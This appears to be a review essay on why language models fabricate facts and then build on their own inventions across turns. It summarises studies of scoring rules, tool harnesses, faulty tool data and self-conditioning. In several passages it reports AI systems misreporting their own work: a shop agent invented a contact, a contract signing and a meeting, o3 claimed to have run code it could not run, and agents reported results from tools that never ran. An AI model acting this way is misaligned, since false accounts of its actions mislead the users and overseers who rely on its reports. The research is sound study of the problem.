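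No Linux machine was running. The file persisted because the transcript given to the model still included the command that created it. Degrave had asked for a convincing terminal, so he could reasonably have called it a mistake if the file had been missing from later output. A model that extends invented logs in a security investigation may be using the same skill.

Degrave's request also shows how little a fiction may differ from a fabrication. He had asked for output without explanations, so only his opening message indicated that the computer was imaginary. Someone who saw the later commands without that message could not tell the output from a real terminal's.

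### Labels that did not last

Parts of the AI Fiesta case fit this view well, because the models labelled several outputs "simulated" or "hypothetical" and kept adding detail. But Arjun had asked for a search of a file store, not a story, so a model introduced the fictional frame.

This view makes it harder to explain a later response, which classed some of the values as "REAL" and attributed them to files. If everyone still understood the scene as fiction, the answer to a direct question about what was real should have been that none of it was. In *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination*, Arjun calls such a shift from fiction to claims of fact "simulation drift" and recommends that developers test for it before release.

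A defender of this view could say that the word "REAL" also belonged to the scene, since an investigator in a story, asked to sort the evidence, would mark some of it as genuine and say where it came from. This is possible, but it makes the view very hard to test, because no output could count against it if a label and its disappearance both count as role-play.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chat model as "role-play all the way down", so for them even a correct answer about the capital of France is a performance by a character who knows geography. They offer this as a way to describe models without attributing human beliefs to them, and they take no position on whether the characters exist inside the model. The term is so broad in this usage that it covers every answer, so it can't explain why one is invented and another is true. The narrower claim, that a model invents because the conversation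 called for fiction, can be tested against evidence.

### Inventions that nobody requested

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how often a model makes up a life story for itself, which Chen calls self-confabulation. A simulated user described a personal experience and invited the model to share one of its own. On about 40 per cent of turns, the model invented details of its own life, such as a pet, a recent breakup or a working-class childhood with a particular mother. Chen could tell that the stories were false without checking any records, because a language model has no childhood.

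With a plain assistant prompt, the rate was still 22 per cent of turns. Chen concludes that the behaviour is a tendency of the model and not simply obedience to a prompt that assigns a role. The result weighs against the narrow claim, since the user asked for an experience and nobody asked the model to invent one. It is less of a problem for Shanahan and colleagues, who would expect a conversation between people sharing memories to lead the model to play a person. An earlier measurement by Chen supports their view. It found almost no invented autobiography in conversations where users relied on the model for support but did not ask about its life.

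Chen then added an instruction telling the model that it had no past. The rate of invention in the model's working notes fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while an unrelated rule had no such effect, so the model could evidently stop inventing. But the instruction also gave the model the relevant fact, and a developer can't warn a model about every server or log file it might invent. A general instruction to state only facts would be a harder test.

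Each turn in Chen's study gave the model a separate chance to invent a memory, and the rates don't show whether one invented memory led to others. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes a case that developed over time. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, set prices, message customers and keep notes.

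On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee objected, the agent replied that it might look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

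Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which the staff said someone had modified the agent to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

The invented meeting is an example of a later fabrication that explains earlier ones. The agent had claimed to be a person, and people had told it that it was software. The story of the joke reconciled these claims, so the agent could stop claiming to be human without admitting that it had invented anything. Anthropic says it does not know exactly what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

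The cartoon address suggests that some of the detail came from fiction. The opening instructions may also have encouraged the agent to play a human, since they gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". But they also described it as a "digital agent" and said that people would do the physical work. Nobody asked it to play a human shopkeeper, and it did not correct itself when real employees objected.

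Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the blazer as evidence for a current version of the role-play view. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many kinds of character, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Most characters in the training text are human, so the model sometimes writes the Assistant as a human too. They also cite OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and described making mistakes while copying a number from the screen.

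Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before they are trained to behave as an assistant, and were unsure how far their description would hold afterwards. Marks and colleagues argue that it largely still holds after that training. Their evidence includes research that found patterns of internal activity for several character traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. Strengthening such a pattern produced more of the behaviour, and examples of the trait in the model's input could also strengthen the pattern. If that applies to long conversations, a transcript full of inventions might lead the model to continue as a character who invents things.

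Marks and colleagues attribute some odd mistakes to the limits of the model writing the character rather than to the character itself, and they are unsure how complete their account is. In the shop, the agent also told customers for a time to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. This mistake doesn't require a human character, because even an AI shopkeeper would have to give customers an account, and the model may simply have produced a wrong one.

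### How to tell role-play from error

Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating a response many times. If the model is making something up, its answers should differ widely in meaning. If it learned a falsehood in training, or its training data went out of date, the answers should mostly agree. In their example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as the champion.

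In a long conversation, this test works only at the turn where a detail first appears, because later attempts will nearly all repeat what is already in the transcript. Even there, the test can show that the model made up the name, but not whether it did so as part of a fiction.

For that, an experimenter would have to change the frame, either by removing whatever asked for fiction and seeing whether the inventions stop, or by leaving the scene in place and plainly asking for facts. Degrave's prompt would have allowed the second method, because he had reserved curly brackets for remarks outside the terminal. He could have used them to ask whether the file existed on any real computer. If the model was continuing a fiction, it should have answered no and then been able to resume the terminal's output.

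A model may continue a fictional role after the prompt requesting it is removed, because the role remains in the transcript. In another experiment, Chen prompted a model to present itself as the user's only support in one set of conversations and to keep its distance in another. Chen then replaced the prompts with a generic one and continued both sets with identical neutral messages. The model's attitudes stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. The earlier attitude returned when Chen deleted the turns that had shifted it, but barely recovered when those turns stayed in the history and the conversation continued. The experiment concerned a model's stance towards users rather than invented facts, but it suggests that a fair test should delete the fictional scene as well as the request, or start a fresh session.

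The known cases give different results under these tests. Chen's model kept inventing memories without an assigned role, but almost stopped when told that it had no memories. In the AI Fiesta case, the inventions continued after a plain question about what was real. The shop agent's instructions described it as software, and colleagues told it that Sarah did not exist, but it went on to invent a contract signing and a meeting. Role-play may explain where the blazer came from, but the agent's statements were still errors for the people who relied on them.

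## The view that training and surrounding software reward a finished answer

A third explanation concerns why a model first invents something, which the consistency view leaves largely unexplained. Developers train and test models on questions where a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, so models learn to guess. The software around a model can add to the problem if it accepts a complete-looking answer without checking that a tool ran. On this view, a model names a nonexistent server because a name looks more like a finished answer than "I don't know" does.

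### Why a guess never scores less than a blank

Most tests of language models work like school exams. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for guessing is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

and the expected score for a blank is 0. A guess can't do worse than a blank, and it does better whenever $p$ is above zero. If a model has to pick a server name from a thousand equally plausible ones, its guess is worth 0.001 points, which is still more than it would get for an honest "I don't know".

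Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They also examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invention.

They propose that tests state a confidence level $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then

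$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The guess at the server name now has an expected score of about −3, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety report, gives results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, the older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and didn't answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

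Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise even earlier, in the first stage of training, and would do so even if every training document were true. To generate only valid statements, a model would have to tell valid statements from false ones, and for some facts it has no way to do so. They derive the bound

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

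Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate when sorting an even mixture of valid and false statements using only the model's probabilities. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. For a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a stranger's birthday, sorting is little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. Since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, the bound is then close to 1.

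"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often a model will get facts such as birthdays wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text.

This estimate transfers poorly to a company's private server. The proof assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text, but the server's name may never have appeared in any document. The proof extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that is tied even more closely to the documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework has no notion of truth, and that a statement counts as a fact if the document distribution contains it.

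The exam argument applies to any question the model can't answer, but it also doesn't fully explain why a model would invent a page of log lines. A guessed birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, while an invented page of log lines has almost none, so its expected score is practically zero, the same as a blank's. The argument explains the invented page only if the model has carried over a habit from questions where guessing raises the score, or if graders give points for convincing inventions.

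There is some evidence that language models tend to guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. But they did not train a model under a different scoring rule, so the link they draw between benchmarks and invention remains an inference.

### Training a model to admit failure

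Models also claim to have done work they haven't done. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code it could not run, and defended the claim with new details. The story about o3's own MacBook Pro, which Marks and colleagues cite, is one such claim.

OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The company suggests that models may learn in training to trick fallible graders, because an answer that succeeds earns a high reward even when the model's own reasoning shows doubt.

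Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. In one request, they asked for the result of some code and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that it can be unclear from the visible answer alone whether a false claim of success is a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or deliberate deception, but they often found evidence of deception in a reasoning model's working notes. They explain how OpenAI's training method could produce this behaviour, and they also offer other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between the explanations.

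For gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, OpenAI changed what it rewarded. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. In some, the browsing tool returned errors. In others, the user asked about an image that wasn't there. OpenAI then measured how often the model's answers misrepresented what it had done or could see:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
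|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with every image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that need web browsing, with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |

In the missing-image test, the model has no chart to describe, so any description is invented. The fall from 87 to 9 per cent is the best evidence here that training affects the first invention. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in many ways besides this reward, and OpenAI tested its own products on the kinds of task it had used in training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader outside test of whether a model declines questions it can't answer. The share of such questions correctly declined rose from 44 to 53 per cent.

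The improvement also didn't fully last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company initially found GPT-5.2 Thinking more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". An integer can't convey that an image is missing, so the model had to either break the format or invent an answer, and it tended to invent one. OpenAI later ran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking and added to them two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

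Rates in ordinary use are far lower than in these tests, which deliberately create the conditions for failure. OpenAI used an automated monitor that reads the models' working notes and found deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. It reports 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures include false claims about which tools ran, invented citations and overconfident answers.

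### When an episode ends before the tool runs

Training is only part of the explanation, because a model depends on the software around it, called a harness, to run a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The model requests a tool in a line marked as an action and finishes with a line marked as the final answer.

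This harness didn't stop the model after the action line, so the model could go on to write a final answer. If both lines appeared in one output, the harness accepted the final answer and ended the episode without running the tool. A model could ask for the weather in a city and, on the next line, report a temperature that no tool had supplied.

Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool output came back but the answer still claimed a result. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 per cent for Hermes 3, an open model built on Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 38.5 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged as fabricated. Gurram had set up the harness to change one detail of the agent's first tool call, but that can't explain the fabrications, because no call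 reached a tool in the fabricated runs.

The commercial models made no tool call in 469 of the runs, and in 462 of these they wrote the action and the final answer together. When Gurram gave Qwen2.5-14B a different interface with a built-in format for tool requests, its rate of real tool calls rose from 61 to 93.5 per cent. It could therefore have reported a result without making a call in at most 6.5 per cent of runs, compared with the 17 per cent in which it did so before.

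A smaller trial suggests that the simulated tools did not cause the fabrication. Four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8 per cent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gurram also shows how grading can favour an invented result. The benchmark's reference answers only described the task, for example "Event deleted". A simple text comparison with these answers passed 63.4 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 306 runs. A stricter program, which checked the tools that ran and the values they returned, passed 5.6 per cent of the same runs.

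Human graders made similar mistakes when they worked from the same references. The majority verdict of three annotators differed from the strict program's in 18 cases. In eight of them, the annotators accepted a plausible result from an agent that had run no tool. In another four, they marked an agent wrong for correctly refusing a request, such as one to book an occupied slot.

Training a model on verdicts like these would reward it for inventing results and penalize it for honest refusals. This could fill the gap in the exam argument, because invented logs can score well if the grader has no real logs to compare them with. The study shows how easily such poor references could mislead a grader, but not that developers use them in training.

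### Answers built on faulty data

Even when a tool runs, it can return bad data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Four agents attempted 30 tasks, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The share of these runs that ended in a confident wrong answer was 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

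Agents fabricated more often when a tool returned only part of the data without an error (38.3 per cent of runs) than when the system refused access to a file (15.3 per cent). When refused access, they admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1 per cent of runs. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported a total revenue of \$32,000, when the correct total was \$48,750.

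Kaynar and colleagues checked that the content of the tool's reply caused the difference by keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs after partial data, 19.8 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after a plain message that the data was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents invented answers less often after many failed attempts, which counts against desperation as the explanation. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that repeated it once or not at all. When the data was partial or corrupted, agents rarely requested it again. The researchers call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time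 it receives it and builds its answer on it.

Their definition of fabrication, though, covers any wrong or unsupported value that an agent presents as fact, so it may include ordinary mistakes that the agent would have made even with working tools. The agent that reported \$32,000 added real rows correctly but failed to notice that half were missing, which is different from making up a server name. Answers given after an agent was refused access are closer to pure invention, so the 15 per cent figure is a better guide to first inventions than the 38 per cent figure.

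### Which cause explains which finding

A harness lets an unfinished job count as finished. Strictly, this doesn't reward the model, because the model doesn't learn during use. But it explains most of what Gurram observed, since in nearly all of the commercial models' runs without a tool call, the model had output a tool request that the harness never ran.

But all 13 models used the same harness, and GPT-4o always called its tools. The models also differed in what they wrote when no tool ran. A judging model found invented results in 28 of GPT-4.1-mini's 30 runs without a tool call, but in only 29 of GPT-4o-mini's 120. Training could explain the difference. Ordinary text prediction may also contribute. In written examples of tool use, a result and an answer follow the request, so a model that isn't stopped after its request may continue the pattern.

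Training is the better explanation for the missing images and the birthday. No tool had to run in either case, and o3 and gpt-5-thinking gave very different results on the same test. Both causes contributed to the answers to the integer prompts, because the required format did not allow an honest answer and the model's training led it to put the format first.

The cause of the faulty-data results is harder to identify. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication after a refusal of access fell from about 15 to 6 per cent. This suggests that these agents could recognise that they lacked the data and had previously answered anyway, which fits the view that models lean towards giving an answer. With partial data, the rate was 38 per cent before the instruction and 40 per cent after it. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows would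 not recognise that the instruction applies.

The main causes of fabrication after partial data, then, are a tool that gave no warning and an agent that didn't check. Removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of this fabrication from 38 to 52 per cent. A monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested reduced fabrication overall but helped least with partial data.

In the AI Fiesta case, either training or the surrounding software could have led the model to produce the first file path. The interface mentioned a search tool, and the model may have requested a search that the harness never ran. Or the model may have had no search tool and written a result because Arjun had asked for one. The refusals from several other models fit both possibilities, since models differ in training and AI Fiesta may not have given them all the same tools.

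### From a first invention to a growing record

Pressure to finish an answer can make a model more likely to name a server that doesn't exist. Its tendency to stay consistent with earlier text can then make it more likely to describe that server's logs at the next turn.

Some invented numbers show how much each contributes. Suppose a user asks five questions about a nonexistent server, and a model with no earlier invention in its transcript makes up an answer 10 per cent of the time. If the five answers were independent, the chance of an unbroken record of five inventions would be $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that once the model has invented something, it builds on it 95 per cent of the time. The chance becomes

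$$0.1 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.081,$$

or about 8 per cent. Consistency has made the record thousands of times more likely, but halving the chance of a first invention would still halve the chance of the whole record.

A persistent user also gives the model more chances to start inventing. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of inventing something on each question, regardless of earlier refusals, the chance of at least one invention in five questions is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because each refusal in the transcript should make another more likely.

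In Gurram's runs, a single planted error often led to a wrong result. The harness changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, so an agent asking about London might receive data for Manchester. When the altered call ran without errors, agents failed 67 per cent of the tasks they had solved in a normal run. In more than half of all the newly wrong runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right detail, although in nearly all of these its original request had been correct. A tendency to stay consistent with its own words should have led the agent to notice the mismatch, so accepting whatever a tool returns seems to be a separate weakness.

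Both pressures may explain the o3 case. A model trained to complete tasks claims to have run some code, then invents a laptop to support the claim when someone questions it. But the pressure to answer could also explain the laptop, because the challenge is another question, and a confident explanation looks more like a finished answer than an admission that it never ran the code.

An experimenter could test whether pressure to answer or consistency drives the growth by asking about a server's logs in two transcripts, one in which the model had already named the server and one in which it had said that it knew of none. The user's question would have to be identical in both, so that the name came only from the model's earlier answer. The model should invent logs about equally often in both transcripts if the cause is pressure to answer, but mainly in the one where it had named the server if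 the cause is consistency. The filler experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to this test, and its results favour consistency, although they did not count new inventions.

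## Whether stronger models and longer reasoning remove the effect

If models build on their inventions because they continue their own earlier text, a more capable model might do so even more, since it is better at continuing text. It might also notice the invention and stop. In experiments with planted errors, making models larger has helped little on its own. Reasoning in working notes before answering removed the effect in one simple task, but reasoning models still went wrong in harder ones.

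### A running sum over a hundred turns

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from an experiment with simple addition. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary stayed in the context window, so the model needed no outside knowledge.

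All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. If a model's accuracy stayed at $p$ for every step and it never repaired a mistake, its chance of getting $t$ steps right in a row would be $p^t$. That chance falls to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps, which is about 69 steps for an accuracy of 99 per cent. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below one half within 15. Its errors became more frequent as the conversation went on.

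The cause could be the growing length of the input or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. Write $A_t(r)$ for the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $r$ of the earlier answers is wrong, and $A_1$ for the accuracy at the first turn. The loss by turn 100 then splits into two parts:

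$$A_1 - A_{100}(r) = [A_1 - A_{100}(0)] + [A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(r)].$$

The first bracket is the loss from length alone, and the second is the loss from the planted errors. Increasing model size largely removed the first loss. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more often when its own earlier errors are in the transcript. They suggest that larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and a transcript full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

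With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models no longer showed the second loss. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it receives. The second is that the input left out the notes from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh, and its new notes did not refer back to its earlier answers.

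Prompting did not have the same effect as this training. Models without the training still made more errors after a faulty history, even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. Telling Google's Gemma 3 models to recheck the earlier total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

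The scoring limits what we can conclude from this result about an invented server. Sinha and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that adds 12 to a false total of 40 and gets 52 is marked correct. By the same standard, a model that accepted an invented server and wrote a consistent log for it would pass. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the notes, because a model that ignored its earlier totals and added everything up again would reach the true total and be marked wrong. The experiment shows that planted errors didn't make the thinking models worse at adding, but it doesn't show that the models recovered from those errors.

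Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark. They judged this by hand from descriptions such as an agent repeating a failed action, which can happen for other reasons.

### Errors that survive a correct verdict

Reasoning looks less effective on harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted problems with zero, one or two wrong drafts in its input, and the prompt told it to check each draft before writing its own solution. The drafts came from the strongest open models on each task, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved some of the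 time.

The table gives simple averages over the four mathematics sets for six of the models:

| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

The two commercial models lost only two or three points, so the strongest models seem much more robust here. But the four sets contain only 60 problems in total, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, so a loss would be hard to measure. The researchers did not run the commercial models on the other tasks because of the cost. Among the open models, larger ones were not consistently more robust. The smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS lost 33 points and the larger version lost 14, but the larger Qwen3 and Nemotron models lost slightly more than the smaller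 ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models lose accuracy because they fail to see that the draft is wrong. They first changed the prompt to say that the draft was incorrect and warn against copying it. On most tasks, accuracy was still well below what it was without a draft. They then looked only at the original runs in which the model had itself judged the draft incorrect. In these runs, GPT-OSS-20B got 28.5 per cent of the problems from one 2024 competition right, compared with 51.9 per cent when it had no draft. This selection should have favoured the model, since it excluded every run in which the model had missed the error.

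The Nemotron models did much better. When they had judged the draft correctly, they regained much of the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than they had with no draft. The comparison between models is rough because each judged the draft correctly on a different set of problems.

Cheng and colleagues tested what carries over from a rejected draft using the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree that shows which numbers the player combined first, and the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. The models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts they made without a draft. This was generally true even after the model had correctly rejected the draft.

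Similarly, a model might acknowledge that a server's hostname was made up and then write a replacement record with the same subnets and the same incident. This is only an analogy, because Cheng and colleagues didn't study invented facts. Most of their tests also presented the draft as something to check, not as the model's own earlier answer. They did have GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solutions repeatedly, and its accuracy declined over the rounds. Accuracy improved when they took a majority vote among independent attempts.

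In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in a conversation as if the model had given them. The user asks a question, the model appears to answer wrongly, and the user asks the same question again without objecting. They repeated this exchange up to ten times before letting the model answer for itself. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37 per cent on average. It fell by 39 per cent when the user suggested the wrong answer instead. In coding, accuracy fell by 36 and 45 per cent respectively, on sets of 50 problems that each model had failed at its first attempt.

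Repetition made the effect stronger. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 10 to 42 per cent, and five mistakes lowered it by 24 to 62 per cent. For a set of difficult four-option science questions, Nam and colleagues picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong ones. After ten repetitions, between 75 and 99 per cent of each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. Random errors would have matched it about a third of the time.

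Nam and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question before they planted errors was only weakly correlated with its accuracy afterwards, and the correlation generally weakened as they planted more errors. They had expected models to keep giving correct answers to questions the models had reliably answered before, but a model could get even these questions wrong once the transcript contained enough wrong answers to them.

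The study gives less evidence about reasoning than about size and skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model for which Nam and colleagues specify a thinking budget, and its accuracy on the shape problems fell along with the others'. The conversations are also odd because their five identical questions with five identical answers look a lot like the solved examples programmers often put in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want. Models may have copied the answer because the format suggested a pattern to follow.

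Another part of the study helps separate consistency from deference to the user. Nam and colleagues asked the three commercial models to take sides on 56 controversial claims. The models chose their less usual side in under 5 per cent of responses. The share rose to 18 per cent when the user supported that side, and to 28 per cent when an earlier answer attributed to the model supported it. On these claims an earlier answer influenced the models more than the user did, whereas in coding the user had more influence.

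### False references in open-ended answers

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in conversations closer to ordinary professional use than adding numbers for a hundred turns. It used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation had three turns. The prompts required the models to cite a source for every factual claim.

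A judging system extracted claims from the answers, searched the web for each cited source and read its full text where possible. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support the claim. For coding, it counted the whole response as hallucinated if the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. To save money, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three citation subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

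Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0 per cent, which fell to 30.2 per cent with web search. GPT-5.2 did best with thinking and web search, at 38.2 per cent. These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A real source cited with the wrong year counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that its source only partly supports. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97 per cent of references but on only 88 per cent of decisions about whether the source supported the claim.

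In the three subjects that required citations, the rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, and they counted how many of the false references in first answers to research questions came back later:

| Model | Average hallucination rate, no web search | False first-turn references that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 16 of 299 (5.4%) |
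| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 21 of 223 (9.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 34 of 166 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 19 of 152 (12.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 10 of 256 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8% | 21 of 331 (6.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 16 of 433 (3.7%) |

More capable models generally invented less, but they were no less likely to repeat an invention. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer false references than GPT-5 in its first answers but repeated about twice as many of them. Thinking was associated with more repetition in GPT-5 and less in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, so it had no consistent effect.

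The recurring references are weak evidence for why the rates rose. Between 80 and 96 per cent of the false references never recurred, and the follow-up questions may have been harder to answer with real sources. The simulated user could also see the earlier answers, so it could have brought a false source back by asking about it by name, much as Arjun asked about the tables and logs in the AI Fiesta case. Fan and colleagues could not separate these causes because they did not replace the earlier answers with unrelated text, as Huang and colleagues did in their filler experiment. However, their count of recurring references would miss a new false claim that a model built on an old one without repeating the reference.

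In coding conversations, the rates fell from turn to turn. The conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case, which left the model less to invent. The user's request at each turn can evidently matter more than the errors already in the transcript.

Longer reasoning did not steadily reduce hallucinations either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4 per cent of claims without reasoning, 28.8 per cent at low effort, 33.5 per cent at medium and 25.7 per cent at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort increased. Opus cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high, so a similar error rate applied to more references.

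In a smaller experiment on where the first invention comes from, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about others they had made up. Models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items and to guess about the obscure ones. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes the obscure items as a "dangerous middle zone", where a question seems answerable and the model fills in the likeliest details. Models might treat a made-up server like one of these obscure items after a few turns, since the transcript by then contains real-looking information about it. Fan and colleagues did not test this, because they asked each question on its own.

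### When a model can work the answer out again

Reasoning may help only where a model can recompute the answer, which would reconcile these results. In the running sum, the dictionary and every word the user supplied are still in the context window, so a model can check any earlier total. When a model continues an invented log, it can reason at length about which address should appear in the next line, but it has nothing to recompute and can reason only from its own earlier answers.

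A model can't work out whether a research paper exists by thinking alone, and thinking had no consistent effect on how often false references recurred. Web search gives the model something to check against, and on research questions it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-thinking. But a search helps only if it runs, and Gurram found models reporting results that no tool had returned.

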